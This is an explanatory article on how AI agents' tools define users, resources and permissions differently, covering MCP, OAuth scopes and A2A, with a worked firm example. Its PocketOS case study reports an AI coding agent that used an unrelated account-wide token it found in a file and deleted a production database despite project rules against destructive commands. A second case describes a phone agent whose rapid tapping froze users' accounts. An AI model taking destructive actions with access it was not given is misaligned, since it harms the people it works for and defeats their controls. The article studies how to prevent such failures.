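# Inconsistent meanings of permissions and entities across AI agents' tools

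## How agents use tools and how access rules work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool is an operation, or a group of operations, that the agent can call, such as sending an email or deleting a file. An agent in an office may use a dozen tools, each from a different maker, and the makers decided separately who counts as a user, what counts as one item of data and what a permission allows. The result can be a meaning mismatch, in which two tools use the same word for different things or different words for the same thing. These mismatches are an old nuisance in computing, but they become a safety problem with agents because a rule written in one tool's terms can permit, in another tool, what it was meant to prevent.

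Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 tools for AI agents on 19,388 public servers, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. The count excludes private tools that firms build for themselves, and it does not measure how often agents call each tool. Across the 3,854 servers for which Stein collected download figures, the share of downloads that went to tools for changing things, rather than reading or analysing them, rose from 27% to 65% over the same period.

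In this example, a firm's assistant is an agent that works with four systems: a chat service, a document store, a customer database and a cloud host, which rents computers to the firm. The firm has given the assistant one policy: "The assistant may read and change only the records of customers assigned to the person asking, and may delete nothing in production." Production means the live systems that a business depends on, as opposed to copies for testing. Ines, an account manager, types into the chat: "Halden Foods has moved to 14 Quay Street. Update their record and clear out the old copies."

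### From a sentence to a tool call

The assistant runs inside a host, the application that holds the conversation and passes it to the language model. Four server programs stand between the host and the four systems, one in front of each. Host and servers communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard by which agents call tools that separate server programs offer. The project behind it, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host runs a separate client for each server, and each client talks to that server alone. The messages between them follow the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), and Ines's request takes this path:

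1. The client asks its server for a list of tools. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments that the tool takes.
2. The host gives the model Ines's sentence together with these descriptions. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments.
3. The client sends this choice to the server.
4. The server turns the call into a request in the format of the service behind it, and the service carries the request out or refuses it.
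5. The result comes back through the server and the client to the model, which makes another call or answers Ines.

Stripped of its technical wrapping, the message in step 3 might look like this:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "update_record",
            "arguments": {"record_id": "C-2041",
                          "delivery_address": "14 Quay Street"}}}
```

A one-sentence request often leads to several tool calls. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) gives the example of a traveller who asks for a flight from London to New York, where the booking system has separate tools for search, seat selection, reservation and payment. Each call can go wrong, and each needs its own decision about whether to allow it.

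The message above does not include Ines's sentence. The Model Context Protocol deliberately keeps the full conversation with the host, and servers should not see it or each other. This helps protect privacy, but it also means that the server for the customer database receives a record number and an address, and nothing that shows whether C-2041 is the customer Ines meant. A server can reply with a request for more input, such as a confirmation, but only if its developer anticipated the need.

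The host has access to much more information, though not to what happens inside the servers. Its only information about a tool is the server's own description, and clients must treat a server's notes on how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server itself. The Model Context Protocol documentation for Python programmers also calls a server's name "self-reported and unverified" and rules out any use of it for security. The service at the far end has the least information. It receives a request from the MCP server, under whatever credential that server presents, and may have no sign that an agent or an account manager was involved. Tracing does not stop a bad call, but it helps engineers reconstruct the call's path afterwards. The July 2026 version of the standard fixes the names of the tracking fields, so that, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), a single trace can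 follow a call from the host to whatever the server calls in turn.

A tool's name may not show what a call does. One of the Model Context Protocol examples is a tool named `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a query in the database language SQL. It reads a row if the query begins with SELECT and deletes it if the query begins with DELETE. Since July 2026, messages have also carried the tool name in a header outside the body, so that a gateway, a program that filters calls between clients and servers, can allow or block a call without reading the body. A gateway that checks only the name `execute_sql` cannot distinguish reading from deleting. To forbid deletion, the firm would have to inspect the query, offer the assistant narrower tools or give the server a database account that cannot delete.

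### Authentication, authorization and permissions

Somewhere along this path, a program has to decide whether the change of address may go ahead. This requires authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorization, which determines whether that party may do what is requested. People often confuse the two. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that a system can identify exactly which agent sent a request without being able to determine whether that agent may take a particular action for a particular person. They also treat the model's choice of a tool as only a proposal, so another program still has to check identities, decide whether to allow the action and enforce that decision.

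A handful of terms describe any such decision:

- The **principal** is the person, program or agent in whose name a system decides whether to allow a request. For the change of address this could be Ines, the assistant or the MCP server's own account, and the answer may differ for each.
- The **resource** is the thing that the request reads or changes, here record C-2041. Knowing the number gives nobody a right to the record.
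- A **permission** is a named right, defined by one system, to perform certain operations on certain resources. The customer database might have one called `record.edit`.
- A **role** is a named bundle of permissions that an administrator can give to many principals at once, such as "account manager".
- A **policy** is the rule or set of rules that decides which requests to allow.

Roles are the most common way to organise permissions in a firm, but they do not fit this firm's policy well. An "account manager" role can let its holders edit customer records in general. Under the policy, Ines may edit the record of Halden Foods because someone assigned that customer to her, but her colleague may not. Surapani and colleagues list relationship-based access control, which grants access based on ties such as ownership or membership, as a separate model for such cases. It works only in systems that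 record the relevant relationship. The customer database probably records who looks after which customer, but the cloud host has no reason to.

The MCP specification requires servers to "implement proper access controls" but leaves their makers to decide what is proper. Errico and colleagues write that the protocol specifies how the parties communicate but does not enforce access rules. Two servers can therefore both follow the standard while one allows a request that the other refuses.

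### Access tokens and scopes

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes one optional way for a server to check requests when clients reach it over the web. A server on the same machine as the host instead takes its credentials from that machine's settings, so it acts with whatever rights those credentials give it.

The web method builds on OAuth, an older standard for giving an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that needs a user's photos from a photo-sharing site. The user signs in at an authorization server trusted by the photo site and approves the access. The authorization server then issues the printing service an access token, a credential that a program presents to a service to show what it may do. In MCP, the client takes the place of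 the printing service and the MCP server takes the place of the photo site.

Access tokens come in several formats. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, gives a complete example in a common one. These are its main fields:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | the authorization server's address | who issued the token |
| `sub` | 5ba552d67 | the principal that the token is about |
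| `aud` | the photo site's counterpart: one service's address | the service that should accept the token |
| `client_id` | s6BhdRkqt3 | the application that asked for the token |
| `iat`, `exp` | 1618354090, 1639528912 | issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970 (13 April and 15 December 2021) |
| `scope` | openid profile reademail | the permissions that come with the token |

The authorization server signs the token, so nobody can alter it unnoticed. A service that receives it must check the signature, the issuer, the expiry time and whether `aud` contains its own address. These checks are exact, but services can interpret the `scope` and `sub` fields differently.

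A scope is a permission as written in an OAuth access token. The example contains three, and one of them, `reademail`, is ambiguous. It could let an application read either the user's email address or the user's email messages. The token doesn't show which is meant, because under Hardt's standard each authorization server defines its own scope strings. Scopes are also coarse-grained. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as `files.read` does not specify which set of documents a task concerns or what the task is for. A token for Ines's request can include a scope for editing customer records, but the customer database still has to determine which customers are hers.

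`sub` can identify two kinds of principal. It should identify the person who approved the access, or the application if it obtained the token on its own behalf. A service that assumes `sub` is always the person making the request will get Ines's identifier in some tokens and the assistant's in others.

Permissions can also accumulate while the assistant works. Suppose its token for the document store has the scope `files:read` and the model tries to change a file. The server should refuse and name the missing scope, `files:write`. The client can then request a token that covers both the new scope and those it requested before. This keeps Ines from losing access halfway through a job, but the assistant ends the job with more access than it started with.

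Each token is valid for only one MCP server, and the server must reject tokens meant for others. If the service behind the server is a separate system, the server therefore needs another credential to reach it. This is often the server's own account, with wider permissions than Ines has, which creates a risk of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it.

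Agents can also pass work to other agents, such as one that the cloud host runs for its customers. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for this. Each agent publishes an agent card, which in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* includes its identity, skills and security requirements. Other agents read the card and send tasks to that agent. They can do so without access to each other's internals, according to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, as the foundation announced in *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Roughly, MCP standardises how an agent finds and calls tools, and A2A standardises how agents find each other, hand over tasks and return results. The meaning of a term such as "customer" still depends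 on the tool.

### One policy in four tools

The firm's policy is a single sentence of ordinary English, and a manager would probably see nothing unclear in it. To enforce it, though, someone has to connect its words to things that each system stores. Here is how the words might come out:

| Term in the policy | Chat service | Document store | Customer database | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
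| "person asking" | whoever typed the message | the employee who first connected the assistant | the assistant's own account | the role under which the assistant signed in |
| "record" | a message | a file | a row in a table | an entry that links a web address to a computer |
| "customer" | a guest company in a shared channel | a folder with a company's name on it | an account, which may cover several companies | the firm itself, which pays the bill |
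| "assigned" | belongs to the customer's channel | can open the folder | appears in the account's "owner" field | appears in a computer's "owner" label |
| "delete" | hide a message but keep an archive copy | move a file to the bin for 30 days | mark a row as inactive | destroy a disk at once |
| "production" | no equivalent | the factory department's folder | the live database | anything with the label `env=prod` |

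Each of these readings makes sense for the work its system does, and someone who used only that system might never notice a problem.

The second half of Ines's request was to "clear out the old copies". The assistant searches the cloud host and finds a disk named `halden-old`. The live customer database still reads past orders from this disk, so the policy's author would have counted it as production. But nobody had labelled it `env=prod`. The cloud host checks for the label, does not find it and destroys the disk. The token was valid, the assistant's role allowed it to delete things outside production, and the check ran as an engineer had set it up.

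This is a policy gap, an action that a policy's author meant to forbid but that a system allows because a term has a different meaning there. The same policy has a less obvious gap in the document store. If "assigned" there means "can open the folder", and someone shared the whole customer directory with all staff for convenience, then every customer is assigned to everybody. The assistant can then show Ines a colleague's contracts, and change them if the sharing settings allow it.

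In a policy gap, every part of the system does what its maker or administrator intended, so testing each tool by itself may well reveal nothing wrong. A stolen token, a server bug or a model that doesn't follow its instructions could do the same damage, but in those cases some part has failed and an engineer can look for it.

Differences in meaning can also make a tool err on the safe side by refusing too much. If the customer database lists Halden Foods under a regional team instead of under Ines, it will refuse her change of address even though the policy's author would have allowed it. She will notice at once and complain. When a tool allows too much, nobody complains, and the firm may learn about the disk only when somebody asks for last year's orders.

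## Recording what each tool means by user, resource and permission

The firm lost its disk because nobody had asked what the cloud host meant by "production", which covered only things with the label `env=prod`. An inventory of meanings records such definitions in a table, with one line for each term in each tool, stating what the tool stores or does under that term. The inventory comes first because all the later work, such as translating terms or comparing permissions, relies on its entries.

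Starting from the words of the policy is easier than starting from the tools' manuals, because the policy contains perhaps six terms and the manuals contain hundreds. For "delete", the firm would list every operation in each tool that can make something disappear, whatever the operation is called, and then find out what each one does. Documentation covers part of this. An engineer can find out the rest by deleting a test file and checking whether it can be restored and for how long.

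Software can help with this inventory but probably can't complete it. Rahm and Bernstein (2001), in *A survey of approaches to automatic schema matching*, reviewed programs that work out which fields in two databases correspond. They concluded that no program could find every match in general, because designers leave some of the meaning unstated and often undocumented. Bouquet, Ehrig and colleagues (2005), in *Specification of a common framework for characterizing alignment*, add that any formal description of a subject rests on implicit assumptions, however hard its designers try to be objective. A program should therefore propose matches, and a person should accept, reject or change them. A language model can now read a tool's manual and draft most of an inventory in minutes, but someone has to find the undocumented meanings by testing the tool or asking its maker.

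### Kinds of meaning mismatch

Researchers have studied these problems since the early 1980s, when organisations began to link databases that separate teams had built. Their categories apply to permissions with little change, but a wrong match between permissions can let somebody do something they shouldn't be allowed to do, rather than produce a wrong answer as it usually does between databases.

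Two tools can use the same word for different things. *Semantic and schematic similarities between database objects* (Kashyap and Sheth, 1996) gives the example of two databases that each have a table named TICKETS, one for cinema tickets and one for traffic violations. In access control, Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of computers, puts every user whose identity it has confirmed into a built-in group called `system:authenticated`. On Google's hosted version, Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), this group covers anyone who has signed in with a Google account, including every Gmail user, according to Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC*. An administrator could easily assume that it covers only the firm's own staff and programs. Google advises customers not to add any roles to the group, since anyone can create a Google account.

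Orca Security, which sells cloud-security software, scanned about 250,000 GKE clusters and found 1,300 whose administrators had given the group extra roles. In 108 of these, anyone with a Google account could take full control, list the passwords and keys stored across the cluster, or change and delete things in it. Orca says administrators expected the group to have a narrower meaning, as it does on Amazon's and Microsoft's hosted versions. Dark Reading's *Google Kubernetes Clusters Suffer Widespread Exposure to External Attackers* (2024) reported the same explanation. A scan can't show what the administrators believed, but it is hard to think of another reason to give the public access to a firm's passwords. Google treats the behaviour as intended, but since version 1.28 it has blocked the group from receiving the full-control role. Administrators can still give it other roles.

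Tools may use different words for the same thing. One database may have a table of EMPLOYEES and another a table of WORKERS, with the same people in both. In Kubernetes, `get` fetches one object and `list` fetches all objects of a type, and either can reveal a stored password. If an engineer enforces a policy against reading passwords by withholding only `get`, an agent that has `list` can still read all of them. Deletion also has two names, `delete` and `deletecollection`, so a filter that checks only for `delete` would let an agent delete a whole set of objects at once.

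**Tools can differ in granularity.** Kashyap and Sheth describe one database that records ships and another that records convoys. A program can look up a ship's convoy, but it can't tell from a convoy which ship somebody meant. Permissions have the same problem. Suppose the customer database keeps Halden Foods and two sister companies in one account, and Ines looks after only Halden Foods. If the database can grant access only to whole accounts, she gets access to all three companies or none. Granularity can also vary between operations in a single tool. A Kubernetes administrator can limit the right to update to one named object, but can't limit the right to list in the same way.

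**Different units or defaults.** NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one program reported the effect of its thrusters in pound-force seconds and another read the figures as newton-seconds, which led the spacecraft to fly far too low over Mars. An access token's expiry time can be misread in the same way. Bertocci's example token gives it in seconds, so a service that read it as milliseconds would place the expiry in January 1970 and refuse the token. If the issuer wrote milliseconds and the service read seconds, the token would stay valid for about 50,000 years.

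Defaults are harder to spot because they apply when something is left unstated. Kashyap and Sheth give the example of a table of graduate students that has no column for the type of student, because everyone in it is a graduate. In a Kubernetes rule, an optional field named `resourceNames` limits the rule to particular objects, and a rule without the field covers every object of that type. Similarly, under the cloud host Railway's *Public API*, choosing "No workspace" when creating a token gives it access to everything in the account. An engineer used to systems where an empty field means no access would wrongly assume that both of these defaults grant none.

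**Different identity criteria.** Two systems can use different rules to decide whether two records refer to the same thing. In Kashyap and Sheth's example, one database identifies students by social security number and another by name. Names are risky identifiers because people can reuse them. Google Cloud warns that if a firm deletes a user but leaves the user's role assignment in place, anyone who then creates an account with the same name inherits the role. In a system that gives each account a permanent number, the new account would start without that role. A field's name can also mislead. In Orca's tests, the `principalEmail` field in Google's logs contained a 21-digit number instead of an email address.

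Whether two terms match can also depend on their purpose. Rahm and Bernstein note that "salary" and "income" may be the same thing in a payroll program but not in a tax program. Similarly, the cloud host's "owner" label may be good enough for billing the right department but useless for deciding who may delete a disk. The inventory should therefore describe each term in relation to how the policy uses it.

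Two tools may define "assigned" the same way but give different results because one still shows last month's assignments. Rewording the policy won't fix this, but the inventory can record how long a change takes to reach each tool.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent ran in the programming tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on a volume, a kind of virtual disk, hosted by Railway. A day later, before anyone knew whether the data would be recovered, Crane gave the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab gave Railway's account soon afterwards in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

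According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it hit a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent deleted the volume with a single request to Railway's API, the interface that programs use in place of the dashboard. Crane says this took nine seconds. The API did not require confirmation.

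The two accounts agree on most of this but differ on whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane writes that they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that nothing warned him how much the PocketOS token allowed. Abdelwahab replies that a customer could limit a token to one workspace or to one environment within a project, and that outside applications could use OAuth with permissions the user approved. The PocketOS token covered the whole account, which was the broadest option. But Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access.

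On this evidence, Crane was wrong about environments and largely right about operations. The disagreement is partly about the word "scope". Railway limited its ordinary tokens by where they worked, while Crane wanted them limited by what they could do. *The Daily WTF*, a website about software blunders, points out that a project token that could change domains in production could also delete volumes there. A project token would therefore have saved the database only if the domains and the database were in different environments. Neither account shows whether OAuth offered a permission for domains alone.

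Here is how an inventory for PocketOS might have looked on the morning of the deletion:

| Term | Natural reading | Meaning in Railway's API | How to find out beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| token "for domains" | can add and remove domains | can do anything that the account holder can do | check the token's type, or use it for something harmless that has nothing to do with domains |
| "scope" | a list of operations | an account, a workspace or an environment | read the list of token types |
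| "delete" | undo possible for 48 hours, as in the dashboard | immediate, with no undo | delete a spare volume through each interface |
| "staging" | a limit on what the task can affect | no limit on an account-wide token | look up which environment the volume belongs to |
| "backup" | a copy that survives the loss of the original | a copy that disappears with the volume, plus offsite copies that Railway keeps for disasters | read the documentation, then test a restore |
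| "user" | the person who set the staging task | the account behind the token, whether a person, a script or an agent uses it | send a test request and check whose name appears in the log |

Two of these lines need caution. Neither account suggests that anyone relied on the dashboard's 48-hour undo, so the mismatch over "delete" made the damage worse but probably did not cause the deletion. The reading of "staging" comes from the agent, which told Crane, when he asked for an explanation, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model composes such an explanation after the event, and it may not reflect what led to the call. However, nothing checked which environment the volume belonged to. Agents acting on the wrong target is a wider problem with its own remedies.

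The word "backup" caused the most confusion afterwards. Crane believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume, which matched Railway's documentation ("wiping a volume deletes all backups"). He restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab says that Railway later recovered all the data, and that the API call had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) repeats Crane's description of the tokens as fact and does not mention the recovery.

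Within days, Railway changed the API so that deletions there also wait 48 hours. It delayed the deletion of backups too, and promised to review how customers create tokens. In November, Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) announced that a workspace's administrators can see and revoke every workspace token, which previously only the token's creator could do. That would help a firm fill in its inventory. However, the new list covers workspace tokens, and the PocketOS token was an account token, so an administrator might still miss a similar one.

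### Rival explanations

The PocketOS deletion was possible partly because the token allowed more than the job needed. If the token had worked only for domains, Railway would have refused the deletion, whatever anyone believed about staging or backups. Many engineers would therefore call the case plain over-permissioning and apply the old rule of giving each program the least access it needs.

But the rule works only if people know how much access they are giving. Crane writes that he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. The administrators who gave roles to `system:authenticated` may well have thought they were following the rule by limiting access to "authenticated" users. Advice to grant less would not have helped them until they learned what the name covered. These systems were over-permissioned, and the mismatch helps explain how careful people made them so.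 Many firms, though, knowingly hand out broad tokens to save time, and an inventory would do little for them.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, put the blame on misplaced trust. An agent's permissions stay fixed, they argue, while its trustworthiness rises and falls with the information it takes in and the plans it makes. They call this the trust-authorization mismatch. Their remedy is to score each action before it runs:

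- Trust is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the agent's information and one for its plan.
- Risk is the highest of three numbers, for how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to reverse, and how far its effects reach.
- The system divides trust by risk. It allows the action if the result is high enough, asks a person if the result is marginal, and otherwise refuses.

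Shi and colleagues' main example favours this view. In December 2025, an agent built into a phone tapped the screen so fast while trying to buy tickets that payment and messaging services flagged its users as bots and froze their accounts. The agent had permission to tap the screen, and the users had asked for the tickets. A list of what each permission meant might not have helped, because the problem was how fast the agent tapped. Shi and colleagues score the action at 0.2, far below their threshold of 1.2, but they chose the inputs themselves and already knew the outcome.

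The PocketOS deletion is a harder test for the scoring method. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent's trust score was 0.6. If the system wrongly treated the volume as staging and the deletion as reversible for 48 hours, it might put the risk at 0.3. The result would be 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2, and the deletion would go ahead. With the true facts, the risk would be close to 1 and the result about 0.6, so the system would refuse. Scoring the risk correctly requires knowing whether "delete" is reversible and what the volume holds, which an inventory would record. Shi and colleagues list no defences of their own for the three kinds of risk and leave them to policy.

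They also offer a proof that fixed permissions must fail. No program can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever attempt a forbidden action, because such a program could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. But the proof is about prediction, and a server only has to check each request as it arrives. Railway could have refused this one without knowing anything about the agent.

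These explanations are compatible, and all three seem to apply at PocketOS. One deletion and one scan of Google's clusters are not enough to establish how often a mismatch, rather than haste or a misbehaving model, causes excessive access.

An inventory would probably have shown how much the token could do, that deletions were immediate and that the backups were weak, if somebody had tested the token instead of just recording its intended purpose. PocketOS could then have kept the token away from the agent and stored a copy of its data elsewhere. It could also have put a small program in front of Railway that forwarded only requests about domains.

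An inventory of the agent's official tools, however, might have missed all of this, because the agent deleted the volume by calling the API directly with a token it had found in a file. The inventory therefore has to cover every credential the agent can reach, including forgotten ones. Even a complete inventory would not have stopped the agent from deciding to delete something. Crane's project rules already prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and the agent ran one anyway. An inventory can help prevent this only if someone uses it to change a token or a setting.

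### Columns for a usable inventory

The firm in the example has six policy terms and four tools, so it needs 24 lines, and more if a tool has several interfaces. It should probably begin with irreversible operations. The table below shows the columns and the entry PocketOS would have needed for deleting a volume.

| Column | What to record | Entry for Railway, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and interface | a separate line for the dashboard, the API and any MCP server | Railway's API |
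| Term | the exact name in the tool, and any other names for the same effect | `volumeDelete`; also "wiping" a volume |
| Policy term | the nearest word in the policy, and where the two differ | "delete"; also removes access to backups |
| Principal | whom the tool treats as making the request | the account behind the token |
| Identifier | what picks out the resource, and whether someone can reuse it | a volume ID that doesn't show the environment; reuse unknown |
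| Smallest unit | the narrowest limit available, by place and by operation | one environment; no limit by operation for ordinary tokens |
| Blanks and units | what an empty field means, and the unit of each number | no workspace chosen: the whole account |
| Undo | how, for how long and by whom | none in the API; 48 hours in the dashboard |
| Delay | how long a change elsewhere takes to reach the tool | unknown |
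| Credentials | every token or account that allows the operation, and where copies are | an account token in an unrelated file |
| Sign of refusal | what the tool sends back when it says no | see below |
| Evidence | documentation, test or guess, with the date | a test on a spare volume |

How a tool signals a refusal matters because an agent plans its next step from the reply. According to Railway's current documentation, a denied request can still return status 200, the usual web code for success, with the refusal further down in the message. The same page's advice on retries treats a 200 as a sign that a change went through. An agent that checked only the code could report that it had deleted a volume when the request had been refused, and carry on as if the volume no longer existed.

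"Unknown" is a better entry than a guess that looks like a fact, because it shows the next engineer what to test. The date is just as important. Railway's entry under "undo" would have changed from nothing to 48 hours within days of the deletion, and without a date, an engineer couldn't have known whether the entry was written before or after the change.

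## Choosing a way to translate between vocabularies

With an inventory, an engineer can look up what "delete" does in each tool, but still needs a way to translate a rule about deletion from one tool's terms into another's. The firm could define one shared vocabulary and map every tool's terms to it, write a separate mapping for each pair of tools, or write no mappings and let the language model infer what each term means as it works.

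A shared vocabulary needs the fewest mappings once there are more than three tools. A firm with 12 tools would write 12 mappings, one from each tool to the shared terms. Mapping every pair of tools directly would take 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66. A thirteenth tool would add one mapping under a shared vocabulary and 12 under pairwise mapping. The four tools in the example would need 4 mappings with a shared vocabulary and 6 in pairs, so the saving hardly matters.

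The figure of 66 is also a worst case, because a firm needs a mapping only between tools that have to agree about something, and the chat service and the cloud host may never have to. Mapping in pairs can be more precise than using a shared vocabulary. If two tools both distinguish between suggesting a change and making one, a direct mapping can keep that distinction, while a shared vocabulary with only "read" and "write" loses it.

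The difficulty of agreeing on terms is the usual objection to a shared vocabulary, and it is a serious problem for a whole industry but less so for one firm with one policy. The inventory already matches each tool's terms to the nearest words in the policy, so the firm already has most of a small shared vocabulary.

### Relations between terms

Many mappings are just lists of pairs: this term here, that term there. For permissions this isn't enough, because the two terms in a pair often cover different things. If we treat each term as the set of operations or records that it covers, two terms can relate in five ways:

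| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | both cover exactly the same things | "view" in the document store and "read" in the shared vocabulary |
| Broader | the first covers everything the second does, and more | "write" in the shared vocabulary and "comment" in the document store |
| Narrower | the second covers everything the first does, and more | "comment" and "write" |
| Overlapping | they have something in common, but each also covers things the other doesn't | "moderate" in the chat service (hide messages, mute members) and "delete" in the policy |
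| No counterpart | nothing in the other tool corresponds | "production" in the chat service |

Suppose the document store has three permissions. "Comment" lets a user attach a note, "suggest" lets them propose a change that takes effect only if the owner accepts it, and "edit" lets them change the text directly. The shared vocabulary has only "write", so an engineer maps all three to it.

An outside lawyer has "suggest" access to the Halden Foods contract. Ines asks the assistant to set up the same access in the document store the firm is moving to. The assistant translates "suggest" into "write", and then "write" into the new store's "edit". The lawyer can now change the contract without approval. Each step looks reasonable by itself, since suggesting a change is a kind of writing and "edit" is what most people mean by "write". Losing these distinctions can also make access too strict. If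 the policy forbids an intern to "write", the intern can't leave a comment either.

One remedy is to give the shared vocabulary three terms instead of one. Another is to record "suggest" as narrower than "write", so that a program can detect that the translation isn't simply reversible. Whoever writes the policy then decides what the program should do instead.

### Shared vocabularies in earlier agent systems

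Agent researchers tried shared vocabularies more than twenty years ago. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, designed a language in which agents from different makers could send each other messages. A message could include a field naming an ontology, which is a formal description of the terms used in a subject and how they relate. FIPA's specification of message structure (2001) defines this as the ontology "used to give a meaning to the symbols in the content expression". The sender could leave the field out if the agents involved already knew which ontology applied.

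This field let a message about a "customer" point to the sender's intended definition, but that was little help to a receiver that used a different ontology. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) calls the field "merely a label" and says that FIPA had no mechanism for aligning two ontologies.

That is a fair description of the message language, but FIPA did try to fill the gap. In a separate experimental specification, FIPA (2001) described an "ontology agent" that other agents could ask for a translation. In one of its examples, two databases of aircraft parts use different headings for the same field, "name" in one and "nomenclature" in the other. But the service was optional, and it could translate only where somebody had already supplied a mapping. The specification describes translation as "in general very difficult"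 and allows an ontology agent to answer that it can't do it. Bailin and Truszkowski, in *Ontology negotiation between intelligent information agents*, proposed instead that agents with different ontologies negotiate over meaning.

The ontology specification also distinguishes two ways a translation can be imperfect. In one example, a French vocabulary has words for lemon, orange and grapefruit, which it groups as citrus fruit, and for apple and pear. An English one has only lemon, orange and apple. Translating from French into English loses grapefruit, pear and the citrus group, but everything that remains is still true. In the other example, a vocabulary for Chinese cooking groups coriander with parsley because cooks use the leaves, while one for European cooking groups it with pepper because cooks use the seeds. Translating "coriander" as "coriander" picks out the right plant, but statements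 about parsley no longer apply to it.

For a safety policy, a term that two tools categorize differently is probably worse than a term with no translation. An engineer is likely to notice a missing translation. But if a rule protects everything filed under "customer records", and another tool files the same invoices under "accounting", the rule no longer covers them there, even though the word "invoice" translates correctly.

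After FIPA, many researchers turned to the Semantic Web, a plan to label online data with machine-readable meanings. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) attributes its limited adoption to the difficulty of agreeing on large ontologies and the effort of labelling the data. The paper describes how interpretation moved from the agents' platform to the data, and now to the language model, which has learned the usual meanings of words from large amounts of text. Today's standards for agents reflect this shift.

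### What MCP and A2A leave to the model

MCP and A2A specify the format of messages in detail but leave most of the meaning to descriptions in ordinary language. An MCP tool's schema can require an argument to be a number or text, so a program can reject a call with the wrong type, but it usually can't check what a number stands for.

Two example weather tools in the Model Context Protocol specification give units in different ways. One returns the text "Temperature: 72°F". The other returns a temperature field whose formal type is just "number", and the unit, Celsius, appears only in the field's free-text description. If the second tool returned 72 by mistake, a program that checked the result against the schema would accept it. A model that read the description might notice that 72 degrees Celsius is an unlikely temperature for a city, but the protocol doesn't require it to check.

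Tool names are no more reliable, because they only have to be unique within one server. Two servers can each offer a tool named `search`, one for web pages and the other for customer records. The specification recommends that a host add a prefix to tell them apart, but not the server's own name, because another server may have the same name.

Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, compared 18 standards for agent communication. To assess support for shared meaning, they looked for ways to clarify an ambiguous request, maintain shared context, and verify that an action matches what the sender intended. They found little or no support for any of these in MCP. A2A had explicit support for the first two and partial support for the third, which put it among the best of the 18. These ratings are based on the specifications, so they don't measure how well agents understand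 each other in practice.

MCP's mark for clarification seems slightly harsh, since a server can ask the user for input during a call, as *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) notes. But the developer of a customer database is unlikely to think of asking whether "assigned" means the same thing in the firm's chat service.

Yuan and colleagues give the example of a `book_flight` tool. Its schema can require a destination and a date, but it can't establish whether "booking" means holding a seat or paying for it. Developers therefore put such details into prompts or into small adapter programs called wrappers. Two teams that connect the same pair of tools may then define the same term differently, and neither definition appears in the protocol's messages.

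A group of firms could publish a shared list of permissions as an A2A extension and have their agents declare support for it. Version 1.0.1 of A2A, released in May 2026, allows extensions that add new kinds of data and new requirements. Kang and Diponegoro list four official example extensions, for things such as timestamps and tracing, and none appears to be a vocabulary of permissions.

Fleming and colleagues tested whether a shared schema would help language models handle ambiguous requests. They compared three methods: guessing, deciding freely whether to ask a question, and checking the request against a schema and asking about anything unresolved. On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet answered 35% correctly when it guessed, 44% when it could ask freely and 52% when it used the schema. On flight bookings where the customer had not named an airline, the figures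 were 0%, 67% and 72%.

They then repeated the test without showing the model the list of possible meanings. Accuracy on the general-knowledge questions fell from 51% to 35%, close to guessing, but on the flights it did not change. A model can notice a missing airline without a list of airlines, but it is much harder to notice that a complete-looking question has a second reading. Like the general-knowledge questions, the word "assigned" in the firm's policy looks complete, so only a model that has the inventory's list of meanings is likely to notice the choice. The real benefit may be smaller, though, because the simulated user always gave the right answer when asked, and Fleming and colleagues ran each test only once.

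### Read-only and destructive hints

MCP does contain a very small shared vocabulary of its own. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool, and they are still the current set. The project's own review of them, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives their meanings and defaults:

| Annotation | Question it answers | If the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
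| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | no |
| `destructiveHint` | If it changes things, can it destroy something as well as add? | yes |
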